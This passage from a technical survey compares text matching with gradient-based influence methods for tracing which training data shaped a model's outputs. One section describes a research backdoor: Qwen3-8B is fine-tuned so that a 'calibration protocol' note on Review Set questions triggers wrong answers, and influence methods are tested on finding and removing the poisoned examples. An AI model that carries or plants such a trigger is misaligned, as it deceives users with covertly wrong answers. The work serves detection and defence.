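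A search by appearance would return the cat and the dog together. Removing both could leave the prediction unchanged, because their effects would partly cancel. The result also shows only that the most influential pictures tend to be similar, but inferring influence from resemblance requires similar pictures to be influential.

Li and colleagues tested a case in which the examples differ only in whether their labels are correct. They gave wrong labels to a fifth of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained an image classifier on the full set. They used several methods to rank the training photographs by how much each seemed to harm predictions on 5,000 correctly labelled ones, then removed the top 10% and retrained the classifier.

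| Method | Wrong labels in the top 10% | Change in test accuracy after removal (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 20% | −1.7 |
| Representation similarity | 22% | −2.7 |
| Gradient similarity, using the logit | 39% | −0.4 |
| TracIn, using the loss | 54% | +1.1 |
| Influence function, using the hard margin | 78% | +2.2 |
| TracIn, using the logit | 83% | +3.2 |

Similarity was hardly better than guessing. A photograph of a dog looks like a dog whether its label is "dog" or "truck", so its embedding contains little information about the labelling error. The two rows for TracIn also show how much an influence method depends on the behaviour it measures, since changing from the loss to the logit tripled the gain in accuracy.

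Li and colleagues added the missing information by multiplying each similarity score by a *training signal*, which depends on the gap between the model's prediction for a training example and that example's label. This nearly doubled the share of wrong labels in the top 10%, from 22% to 43%.

The improvement was larger on a language model, but it required a second signal. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations, 500 of which ended in a wrong answer. One explained that a car key is about two inches long and then chose "2 feet". They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.10. Plain similarity scored 0.10, and adding only the training signal lowered the score. Adding both the training signal and a *behaviour signal*, which describes how the query's output would have to change to alter the answer, raised the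 score to 0.98. The same combination scored only 0.32 when the vectors came from the last layer instead.

That improved score multiplies the similarity of two examples by what the model learns from one and what it is asked about in the other, so it is no longer ordinary matching. Li and colleagues break down a one-step gradient estimate in the same way. The similarity measure was adequate for finding the wrong answers, but it lacked a sign and a weight for each example.

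### A trigger that is harmless in the wrong context

The same researchers also built a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on three kinds of science question:

- 500 harmful examples came from a "Review Set", contained a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and had a wrong answer.
- 500 harmless examples contained the same kind of note but came from a "Practice Set" and had the right answer.
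- 4,000 clean examples had no note and had the right answer.

The model learned the rule. It gave the wrong answer to 81% of new Review Set questions that included the note, and it answered about 94% correctly when either the note or the Review Set label was missing. Li and colleagues then retrained the model after removing the 500 examples that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Harmful examples among the 500 | Harmless examples with the note | Attack success after retraining |
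| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 10.5% | 10.2% | 81% |
| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 21.2% | 57% |
| Gradient similarity, using the answer's logit | 22.3% | 6.3% | 80% |
| TRAK, using the answer's logit | 19.5% | 7.1% | 81% |
| TracIn, using the answer's logit | 84.3% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Removing all the harmful examples | 100% | 0% | 5% |

Representation similarity selected harmless examples with the note twice as often as chance, because they resemble a triggered question almost as closely as the harmful examples do. Removing all of these harmless examples left the attack's success rate at 81%. TracIn almost never selected them, and removing the 500 examples it did select reduced the attack's success about as much as removing the harmful examples.

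The results for influence methods are mixed. Similarity found more than twice as many harmful examples as gradient similarity or TRAK did. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, it gave the best ranking of any method, scoring 0.63 against 0.46 for TracIn with the answer's logit. On Gemma-2-9B, that version of TracIn did better, scoring 0.86 against 0.26 for similarity. Similarity was also erratic, with attack success that averaged 57% but differed greatly among the three training runs. The removal probably disabled the backdoor in some runs and did little in others.

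The gradient similarity row also tests the unstated premise about other data. The 500 examples chosen by gradient similarity included about 110 that taught the backdoor, yet removing them barely weakened the attack because nearly 400 others taught the same rule.

### Number lists that transmit a favourite animal

Resemblance can miss the cause altogether. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the experiment in four steps:

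1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without telling it anything about wolves.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

With one group of settings, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. A search for text resembling "My favourite animal is the wolf" would not be expected to return "412, 533, 654", but the student had trained only on lists like this after the point when its preferences were still normal.

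The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to each of its weight matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The transfer was weak when this addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Without the system prompt used during fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers. Subliminal learning shows that influence without visible resemblance is possible, but not that it is common.

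A small part of the data carries the signal. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) compared teachers with different favourite animals and found that their number lists differed at only a few positions, called divergence tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss largely prevented the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token becomes when the prompt expresses a preference for owls. On average, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference in a sequence.

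Influence methods should do better here, because they don't depend on what a text appears to be about. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with three animals each. The researchers ranked the training data by estimated influence on naming the animal, divided the ranking into tenths, and trained a separate student on each tenth. If the ranking is right, the student trained on the top tenth should acquire the preference for the animal, and the student trained on the bottom tenth should not.

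EK-FAC worked best of the gradient methods. When it ranked single tokens, the gap between the top and bottom tenths ranged from 25% to 130% of the full effect of fine-tuning across all nine cases. When it ranked entire lists of numbers, three of the nine cases had no detectable gap, perhaps because averaging over a list dilutes the effect of the few tokens that matter. Simple gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. For the animal "dog" in one model, the top tenth of tokens transmitted the preference as strongly as the complete dataset, but the results for "elephant" in the same model were much weaker. The researchers could not explain such differences.

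Someone who suspects a hidden cause of this kind therefore has reason both to try an influence method and to check its result by retraining. Divergence tokens were a better guide at the token level, but finding them requires several teachers with different preferences, which an investigator who doesn't know what trait to look for won't have.

### Documents that teach a method

A more ordinary case of influence without resemblance is a document that teaches how to solve a problem. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the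 slope of a line through two points.

They then looked for the answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. For mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Missing data doesn't explain this, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500.

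The documents that did rank highly often explained the procedure. The top 100 included a document that showed how to calculate a slope with formulas or code for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that works for any two points, which a search for the numbers in the question would be unlikely to find.

Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which fits the idea that the models had learned a general method. Similar wording could have produced the same pattern, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the correlation among the mathematical questions still seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

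These findings rest on estimates, since nobody retrained the models without the slope documents. In a smaller check on fine-tuning data, removing the documents with the highest influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. The five million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rare documents outside the sample might have contained the answers and mattered more, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

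A page about slopes does resemble a question about slopes, and a good text embedding would place them close together. The example is therefore a weaker objection to embeddings, though it remains an objection to word overlap. But if "resemblance" can mean shared words in one case, shared procedure in another and a shared tendency to favour wolves in a third, someone has to know which kind matters before searching. Gradients offer one way to choose, because they compare examples by their effects on the parameters. However, a similarity measure chosen because it agrees with influence isn't independent evidence of influence.

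### Long copied passages

Matching gives the strongest evidence of influence when a model reproduces a long passage word for word. Suppose a model generates 25 tokens that match a document, and that without the document it would have given each token a probability of $q$. It would then have produced the whole run with probability $q^{25}$. For ordinary prose with $q = 0.3$, that is less than one in ten trillion, so the model almost certainly needed the document or another copy of it. For a standard software licence with $q = 0.95$, the probability is 28%, so the model might well have produced the passage anyway.

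Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and gave them the first 25 tokens of each training document. Whenever a model continued with exactly the next 25, they deleted every occurrence of that 50-token sequence from the data. Then they trained a new model from scratch.

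The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some had near-duplicates in the data that differed by a few tokens, some overlapped with shorter passages that the filter had left in, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen that sequence. With a stronger filter that also deleted partial matches, the model completed only about 1% of the sequences.

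Random variation between training runs might explain a few of the lost completions, but not the drop from 40% to 1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the texts resembling a copied passage, as a group, caused the copying. An exact match was often unnecessary because its near-duplicates were enough to cause it.

Many copied passages are also boilerplate, the least informative kind. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated part of this experiment with a one-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that licences and other boilerplate were common among the texts the model had memorised. A tool that displays one page containing a licence may be showing the user one of thousands of interchangeable copies.

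The absence of a match is even weaker evidence that the training data had no influence. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models to complete six chosen texts by training them on short, overlapping pieces, none long enough to count as a match under the usual definitions. Each model could then recite a text that a search of its training data would not find.

### Rare identifiers

When a model produces a long random identifier, the match with a training document is strong evidence of influence. Nobody can guess such a code, and unrelated pages are unlikely to contain it, so the model must have learned it from a document that includes it, unless the code was already in the prompt.

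*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of language models that researchers can use to measure this effect. Each model has a twin trained in the same way, but on data with extra texts inserted. These texts include invented biographies, each with nine details such as a name, a birthday and a random identifier. The researchers chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256. They also removed existing documents that matched the inserted texts so that these counts would be accurate.

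Choosing at random which texts to insert into the training data lets the comparison show causation. If a model recites biographies that were inserted 64 times but not those that were randomly left out, the insertions caused the recitation, because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. This kind of comparison can distinguish texts that a model recites because they are simple from texts that it recites because they occurred often.

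The main results also limit what a match can establish. Models memorised a text less well when the rest of the training data was larger, even with the same number of copies. They could also forget inserted texts that appeared only early in training. A model may therefore have trained on a document that matches the query and retained almost nothing from it. This problem does not arise when the model outputs the identifier, because the output shows that the model remembers it.

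### Arguments from image models and nearest neighbours

A theoretical argument supports matching for image generators. If a diffusion model removed noise perfectly for a finite set of training pictures, its prediction at each step would be an average of those pictures, weighted towards the ones closest to the noisy picture. Closeness would therefore determine how much each picture contributes. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on this mathematics to compare small patches of a generated picture with patches of the training pictures, without needing access to the model.

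However, a perfect denoiser of this sort would only reproduce its training pictures, while real models also generate new ones. Comparing patches is a reasonable way to allow for that, since a new picture may combine familiar parts. But this comparison would still give identical scores to two generators that produced the same picture after different training runs.

The study most often favourable to matching on its face comes from Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*. They took a trained image classifier, removed the nearest neighbours of a test picture from the training data, retrained, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They did the same with the pictures that an influence function ranked highest. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

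| Pictures removed | Predictions changed, nearest neighbours | Predictions changed, influence function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.2% | 23% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 19% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 22% |
| 15 | 23.4% | 19% |
| 20 | 19.5% | 21% |

The two columns are nearly the same, but this is weak evidence that nearest neighbours are as influential as the pictures chosen by the influence function, because retraining alone probably changed about a fifth of the predictions. Removing 20 pictures changed no more predictions than removing one, though it should have changed more if the removals were responsible. Yadav and Chaudhuri did not compare their results with random removals, which would have revealed the effect of retraining. The average loss on the test pictures even fell after they removed the neighbours. Ilyas and colleagues' results also suggest that the removals had little effect, since overturning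 a fifth of predictions on the same dataset took up to 40 pictures chosen carefully with their datamodels.

The influence function was also at a disadvantage because Yadav and Chaudhuri, to save computation, searched only 1,000 training pictures and froze every layer except the last. They suggest that this restricted search may explain why the methods seemed equal. On handwritten digits, neither method changed more than 1% of predictions. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against matching.

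### Conditions to check

Someone who has a match and no means of retraining can still check most of what the inference needs:

1. *The passage is long and hard to predict.* Give its opening words to a model that did not train on the document. If that model continues in the same way, the match is poor evidence.
2. *Few other documents could have taught the same thing.* Search for near-duplicates, shorter overlaps and paraphrases as well as exact copies. If there are many, any conclusion applies to the whole group.
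3. *The document teaches this output in this context.* Compare what follows the shared words, and under what conditions. The page about Ilse Brandt fails because it continues with "Graz", and the harmless backdoor examples fail because they come from the Practice Set.
4. *The model had a good chance of retaining the document.* Find out how often it appeared, at what stage of training, and in how large a dataset. A single early appearance among trillions of tokens is a bad sign, unless the output contains something that only this document could have supplied.
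5. *The output depends on the specific content.* Change the details of the question. If a model also solves the problem with new numbers, it has probably learned a method, and a page containing the original numbers deserves little credit. If it answers "Vienna" for a dozen invented composers, the obituary may have had little to do with its answer about Varga.

A random identifier that a model recites usually passes all five checks, and a distinctive paragraph with only one source comes close. A licence fails the first two. A short factual answer is harder to judge because a model can learn a common fact from many pages that word it differently, or guess it from associations.

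Passing the checks supports the claim that a document, or a group of near-copies, had an influence, but it doesn't measure the size of that influence. The order of a list of matches therefore still doesn't show which document mattered most. Failing the checks also doesn't rule out influence. If a search for text about wolves finds only lists of numbers, those lists may still have influenced what the model says about wolves.

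## Experiments that trace facts in language models

Researchers have relied heavily on facts to compare matching with influence methods, because they can label the sentences that state a fact without retraining a model. Word overlap usually finds those sentences better than gradient methods do, but in several experiments the documents selected by gradient methods affected the model more. Work published in 2026 showed that errors in the gradient methods caused part of this apparent conflict.

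### FTRACE-TREX, the first benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues built the benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, from two existing collections, T-REx and LAMA. T-REx contains encyclopedia abstracts annotated with the facts each sentence states. They made training examples from these sentences by hiding the subject or object of a fact, so that the model had to fill in, for example, "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of France". LAMA supplied the queries, which state the same facts in template sentences with one part hidden. The benchmark has about 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 labelled training examples per query.

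Scoring every example with gradients would have taken too long, so each method ranked a smaller pool for each query. The pool contained all the labelled examples, the top 100 results from BM25, 100 examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random ones. Using a smaller pool helps the slower methods, because it can raise a labelled example's rank but never lower it. It doesn't help BM25, because the pool already includes the examples BM25 ranks highest.

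BM25 still performed best. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.78, where 1 would mean that a labelled example always came first. The gradient method TracIn scored 0.53, and the model's own embeddings scored 0.51. Adding TracIn's scores to BM25's raised the result only to 0.80.

The 0.53 score used gradients from the pretrained mT5 model, before it had trained on these examples. In the more realistic setting, with a fine-tuned model and facts it had learned during fine-tuning, a slightly simpler version of TracIn scored 0.29, compared with 0.47 using the pretrained model. Akyürek and colleagues attributed the drop to saturation: once a model predicts a fact confidently, its loss is close to zero and so is its gradient. If so, TracIn should do worst on facts the model already knew before fine-tuning. They report such a difference, but their table shows almost none, with 0.292 for those facts and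 0.295 for the newly learned ones. Saturation was a reasonable guess in 2022, and later work found better evidence for it.

They also found that including a single uninformative token, the marker that ends the answer, lowered TracIn's result from 0.53 to 0.34.

### Removing the sentences that state the fact

In 2023, Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller mT5 model with 300 million parameters. BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. To test which training examples the model had needed, they then chose 50 facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, removed a set of examples, and fine-tuned again from the same pretrained model. Each result is an average over eight models.

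| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled examples | 10,780 | 12% |

The last row is the surprising one. The models had trained on no example labelled as stating any of these facts, and they still answered 88% of the questions correctly. Park and colleagues suggest three explanations:

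- The labels may be incomplete, so that some sentences stating the facts stayed in the data. They doubt that this explains such a large difference by itself.
- The model may combine facts. It could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence that puts the pyramid in Giza and another that puts Giza in Egypt. The benchmark labels neither.
- The model may learn from the form of a sentence. An example stating that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

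Another possible explanation is that mT5 had already stored many of these facts when it was pretrained on Wikipedia, but could not produce them in the benchmark's format. Fine-tuning would then mainly teach it how to answer, and examples about other people and places could teach that just as well as the labelled ones.

Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low retrieval score was an artefact of the benchmark, not a flaw in TRAK. Their distinction between support and influence remains valid, but later experiments revealed that TRAK also had serious flaws.

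### All the training data of an eight-billion-parameter model

Both experiments used fine-tuning data, although language models learn most of their facts in pretraining. Chang and colleagues pretrained models with 154 million, one billion and eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Each of their 5,415 queries paired a prompt, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", with the correct answer.

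They searched two collections for each query. One contained 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 labelled sentences per fact. This was not the models' training data, so the test shows what the sentences would teach a model and not what they had taught it. The other collection was C4 itself, where a second language model judged whether a passage entailed the fact. To measure influence, they used the tail-patch test, which takes one more training step on a retrieved document. The table gives the results for the largest model:

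| Method | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: rise in the answer's probability | C4: reciprocal rank | C4: rise in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a text embedding model | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Labelled sentences | – | 0.52% | – | – |

The matching methods were much better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's documents influenced the model more. Even the labelled sentences influenced it less than the documents TrackStar chose. The pattern was the same when Chang and colleagues reworded the prompts.

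This test favours gradient methods, and its results depend on how much the model has left to learn. A training step on a labelled sentence raised the probability of the answer by 0.32% when the model already answered correctly, and by 1.10% when it did not. The result is therefore good evidence that sentences stating a fact are not the most effective at raising the probability of an answer in a trained model, but weaker evidence about where the model learned the answer.

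With about 300 distractors per query, as in the earlier experiments, TRAK scored 0.401. Against all 19.6 million sentences it scored 0.001, and the sentences it selected slightly lowered the probability of the correct answer. A larger pool makes any ranking task harder, but Chang and colleagues traced much of the failure to TRAK's correction for well-predicted examples, which uses the average probability over all of an example's tokens. Applying the correction to each token separately raised the score to 0.122.

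Normalising each gradient, by dividing it by its length, mattered too. On C4, a version of TrackStar without the curvature correction raised the answer's probability by 1.95%. Without normalisation as well, the rise was only 0.04%, and the search often returned long, irrelevant passages. This was unexpected because normalisation penalises documents that change the model a lot in general, and some of those should also change the answer a lot. Chang and colleagues infer that normalisation removes noise. If so, the unnormalised scores poorly estimated even the influence of a single training step.

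### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues then examined the passages TrackStar retrieved from C4. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten retrieved passages entailed the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. Across all queries, 62% of the retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer.

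Many of these passages could make the answer likelier without stating it:

- *Common answers.* A passage that repeats a frequent answer may raise its probability for every question of that type. The page that kept repeating "English" is an example, and the invented concert calendar would work in the same way.
- *Names.* The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. The next was a comment on a song with "Addis Ababa" in its title by yet another Alemayehu. The model may have known nothing about Shumye and guessed from the first name.
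- *Partial evidence.* For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, which is Dutch, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. That doesn't entail the answer, but it makes it a good guess.
- *Sentence patterns.* For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. It could teach the model that the name of a place often contains the name of a person.

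Others were probably mistakes. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was a page about a comedy podcast that mentioned neither Cadillac nor Detroit. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages accumulate many small, irrelevant contributions and rank at the top when the gradients of better documents have shrunk. The share of passages that stated the fact also fell for the most common facts, perhaps because the model had learned them early in training. Some queries about these common facts were also badly formed, such as one asking for the country in which "City" is located.

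The same search can help explain wrong answers. The model missed 1,592 queries, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found a passage that entailed the model's answer. Often the answer was acceptable. For instance, the benchmark lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model called him an actor, but he is both. Most of the other passages matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was guessing.

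These categories describe the passages at the top of an estimated ranking, and nobody retrained the model without those passages. The explanation involving Alemayehu is plausible, but a reader could construct a similar one for almost any passage that shares a name with the query.

### Mixed results on other tasks

DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, covers fact tracing, training data selection and the detection of harmful examples. No method was best at all three tasks, and simple baselines were sometimes competitive with influence methods. BM25's advantage in fact tracing was less clear than in the earlier studies, and Yu and colleagues cite DATE-LM as a case in which BM25 trailed influence methods.

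This may be partly because its queries share less wording with the correct documents. DATE-LM also plants false facts and includes a check by retraining. False facts avoid the main weakness of FTRACE-TREX, because a model that learned during pretraining that a person was born in Paris can't also have learned during pretraining that the person was born in Oslo.

The studies disagreed about BM25, but they also used different models, training data and kinds of query. Nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

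### Invented facts, with one feature changed at a time

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues addressed this problem with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on the invented functions described earlier. A second task uses rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to the Birch queue and all others go to the Cedar queue, whether or not they are torn, heavy or locked. The query is about a "valise" with a new combination of properties, and the word "valise" does not appear in the training documents.

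They varied the number of documents per fact and whether distractors were present. For 50 facts, the table gives the share of a fact's $N$ documents that each method ranked in its top $N$. "Gradient similarity" is the plain dot product of gradients, and "final-layer similarity" compares the model's last hidden states.

| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 50 documents each | Functions, 50 documents each, with distractors | Rules, 50 documents each |
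| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Final-layer similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The task was easy for BM25 because rare names link the functions to their documents and each rule has its own set of property words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for data in which shared words are a less reliable clue. But the gradient methods ran on text containing the same names and still failed to find the only documents that could have taught the model the answer.

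The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of documents, because all the models trained for about the same number of steps. A model therefore trained on a document 200 times when it was the only one about its fact, and four times when it was one of 50. Compression also caused part of TRAK's collapse. Its standard setting reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976, its average score on functions without distractors rose from 0.36 to 0.76, but it still scored close to zero with distractors.

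The distractors may have had some real influence, because each one ends with the right answer to a query. Accuracy provides some evidence against this. Models trained with distractors answered 78% to 99% of the questions correctly, depending on the number of documents, while models trained without them answered 89% correctly with one document per fact and 100% with five or more. As a group, the distractors didn't help the model answer. A single distractor might still have raised the probability of its own answer, but nobody tested this by removing them one at a time.

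### Confident tokens and buried evidence

Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its tokens and found two problems.

One is that the tokens stating the fact often contribute almost nothing. After fine-tuning, the model predicts them confidently, and the usual loss has a very small gradient where the model is confident. To see why, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

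$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln p$$

and the alternative that they propose is the negative log-odds,

$$L_{\text{LO}} = -\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -\ln p + \ln(1-p)$$

The slopes of the two losses with respect to $p$ are

$$\frac{dL_{\text{CE}}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{LO}}}{dp} = -\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The first slope is the second multiplied by $1-p$. Both losses depend on the parameters only through $p$, so the chain rule gives the same relation between their gradients:

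$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{LO}}$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient when $p$ is 0.99. Suppose a biography of Ilse Varga mentions her Viennese childhood, and the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.99 and an unrelated word in the biography a probability of 0.20. If their contributions are 8 and 0.5 under the log-odds, they are 0.08 and 0.40 under cross-entropy, so the unrelated word counts five times as much as "Vienna".

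The other problem, which Yu and colleagues call dilution, comes from averaging. If the biography is 200 tokens long and only "Vienna" contributes, its average score under the log-odds is 8/200, or 0.04. A 12-token distractor with a total contribution of 1.2 averages 0.10 and ranks higher. Averaging only the ten largest contributions in each document gives 0.80 for the biography and 0.12 for the distractor.

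Both changes are easy to make in any method that can score single tokens. The next table compares the standard scores with scores that use the log-odds and the top ten tokens, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact:

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
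| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25, unchanged | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the average gain over the three tasks ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity. On functions without distractors, changing the loss alone raised gradient similarity's score from 0.07 to 0.99. With distractors, the score reached only 0.05 because the average still favoured short texts. Adding up the contributions instead of averaging them raised it to 0.85, and using the top ten raised it to 0.99.

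For EK-FAC, by contrast, keeping cross-entropy and using only the top ten tokens was enough to raise the result from 0.59 to 0.89 without distractors and from 0.06 to 0.87 with them. The curvature correction may explain this, because the loss is also flatter where the model is confident, so dividing by the curvature can restore some of what the factor $1-p$ removes.

One document about a sorting rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under cross-entropy and 12th under the log-odds. Cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the items, while the log-odds gave them to the words for the queues, which are the answers.

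TRAK already uses the log-odds, but it then applies a correction for well-predicted examples. The model had nearly memorised the documents from which it had learned the functions, so the correction multiplied their scores by less than 0.01. It multiplied the distractors' scores by between 0.17 and 0.20, so a distractor ranked first for every query. Chang and colleagues had found a closely related fault on Wikipedia sentences.

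The factor $1-p$ is part of the gradient of the loss that the model trained on, and it correctly reflects how little another step on a well-predicted token would change, so it isn't simply an error. Without the factor, the score comes closer to measuring what the document could have taught the model before it knew the answer. That may be closer to what people want from fact tracing, but the derivation can't show that the score without the factor predicts the effect of removing a document. In Park and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, leaving the factor out lowered TRAK's linear datamodeling score from 0.50 to 0.39.

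The models in these tests are also unusual because the fine-tuning that taught them the invented facts considerably weakened their general knowledge. Yu and colleagues checked one model per task on a broad knowledge test, and these models scored 16 to 30 percentage points lower than the original Qwen model, which scored 49.5%.

### Repeating the removal experiment

Yu and colleagues therefore returned to FTRACE-TREX and repeated the removal experiment on a 300-million-parameter mT5 model. They again used 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. This time every method removed 11,522 examples, and they compared the resulting models with models retrained on the full data. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points and, in the last column, the average share of a fact's labelled examples that were removed.

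| How they chose the examples | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Labelled examples included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAK, standard | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, standard | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 27% |
| Gradient similarity, standard | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient similarity, log-odds | 8 | 22 | 22 | 17% |
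| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% |
| Labelled examples | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% |

Using the log-odds increased the effect of every gradient method at every size, and made the effect of TRAK's largest removal almost five times as large. These results come from retraining, so they support the change much better than the derivation does. Using only the top ten tokens made little difference here, raising EK-FAC's largest effect from 44 to 46 points.

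With standard scoring, removing 11,522 training examples that BM25 selected lowered accuracy by 15 points, more than removing those selected by standard TRAK or gradient similarity. The estimate is rough because it has a standard error of 5 points and comes from three training runs, compared with eight for the gradient methods. But it reverses the order that Park and colleagues found, in which removing TRAK's selections had more than three times the effect of removing BM25's.

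Several differences could explain this. Park and colleagues averaged TRAK over ten models trained on random subsets, while Yu and colleagues used a single model. The earlier experiment also removed about 18,000 examples for each method and measured each fall from an assumed accuracy of 100%, because the original fine-tuned model had answered all 50 questions correctly. In the later experiment, models retrained with different random seeds averaged only 86% even with no examples removed.

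If retraining had a similar effect in 2023, it could explain the whole 10% fall for BM25 and most or all of the 12% fall for the labelled examples, but not TRAK's 34%. Models trained without the examples BM25 chose still scored 90%, so retraining alone probably lowered scores by no more than about ten points, which leaves at least 24 points of TRAK's fall unexplained by retraining. The main result of the 2023 experiment therefore still holds, but only for that version of TRAK. The later experiment gives better evidence that the examples BM25 chose mattered at all.

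Many of the influential examples in the later experiment apparently help the model learn how to answer a kind of question, much as Park and colleagues had suggested with the Bulgarian example. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected under the log-odds lowered accuracy by 15 points on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces when the query was about a birthplace. Accuracy on other types of facts changed by at most four points. Removing the labelled examples lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by only one point.

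### How much of the gap is real

For the invented functions, nearly all of the gap between support and influence was estimator error. The model could only have learned a function's value from the documents about that function, so a good influence method should find them. Gradient similarity found 7% of them with the usual loss and nearly all with the log-odds. A low retrieval score from a gradient method can therefore just as easily mean that the method missed the supporting documents as that the model learned the fact from unexpected ones.

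The results for the sorting rules are less conclusive. Even after both changes, the best gradient method found only 55% of the right documents. The method may need further improvement, or documents about one rule may help the model apply others, since they all share a format. Removing the highly ranked documents and retraining would help to decide between these explanations, but no one has done this.

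On FTRACE-TREX, estimator error explains only part of the gap between matching and influence. Switching to the log-odds made the examples chosen by gradient methods more influential and more likely to state the fact, so estimator error caused some of the earlier disagreement. But even the improved rankings contained only about a quarter of the labelled examples. Removing every labelled example had an effect of nine points, which was measured directly by retraining, so a better estimator couldn't change it.

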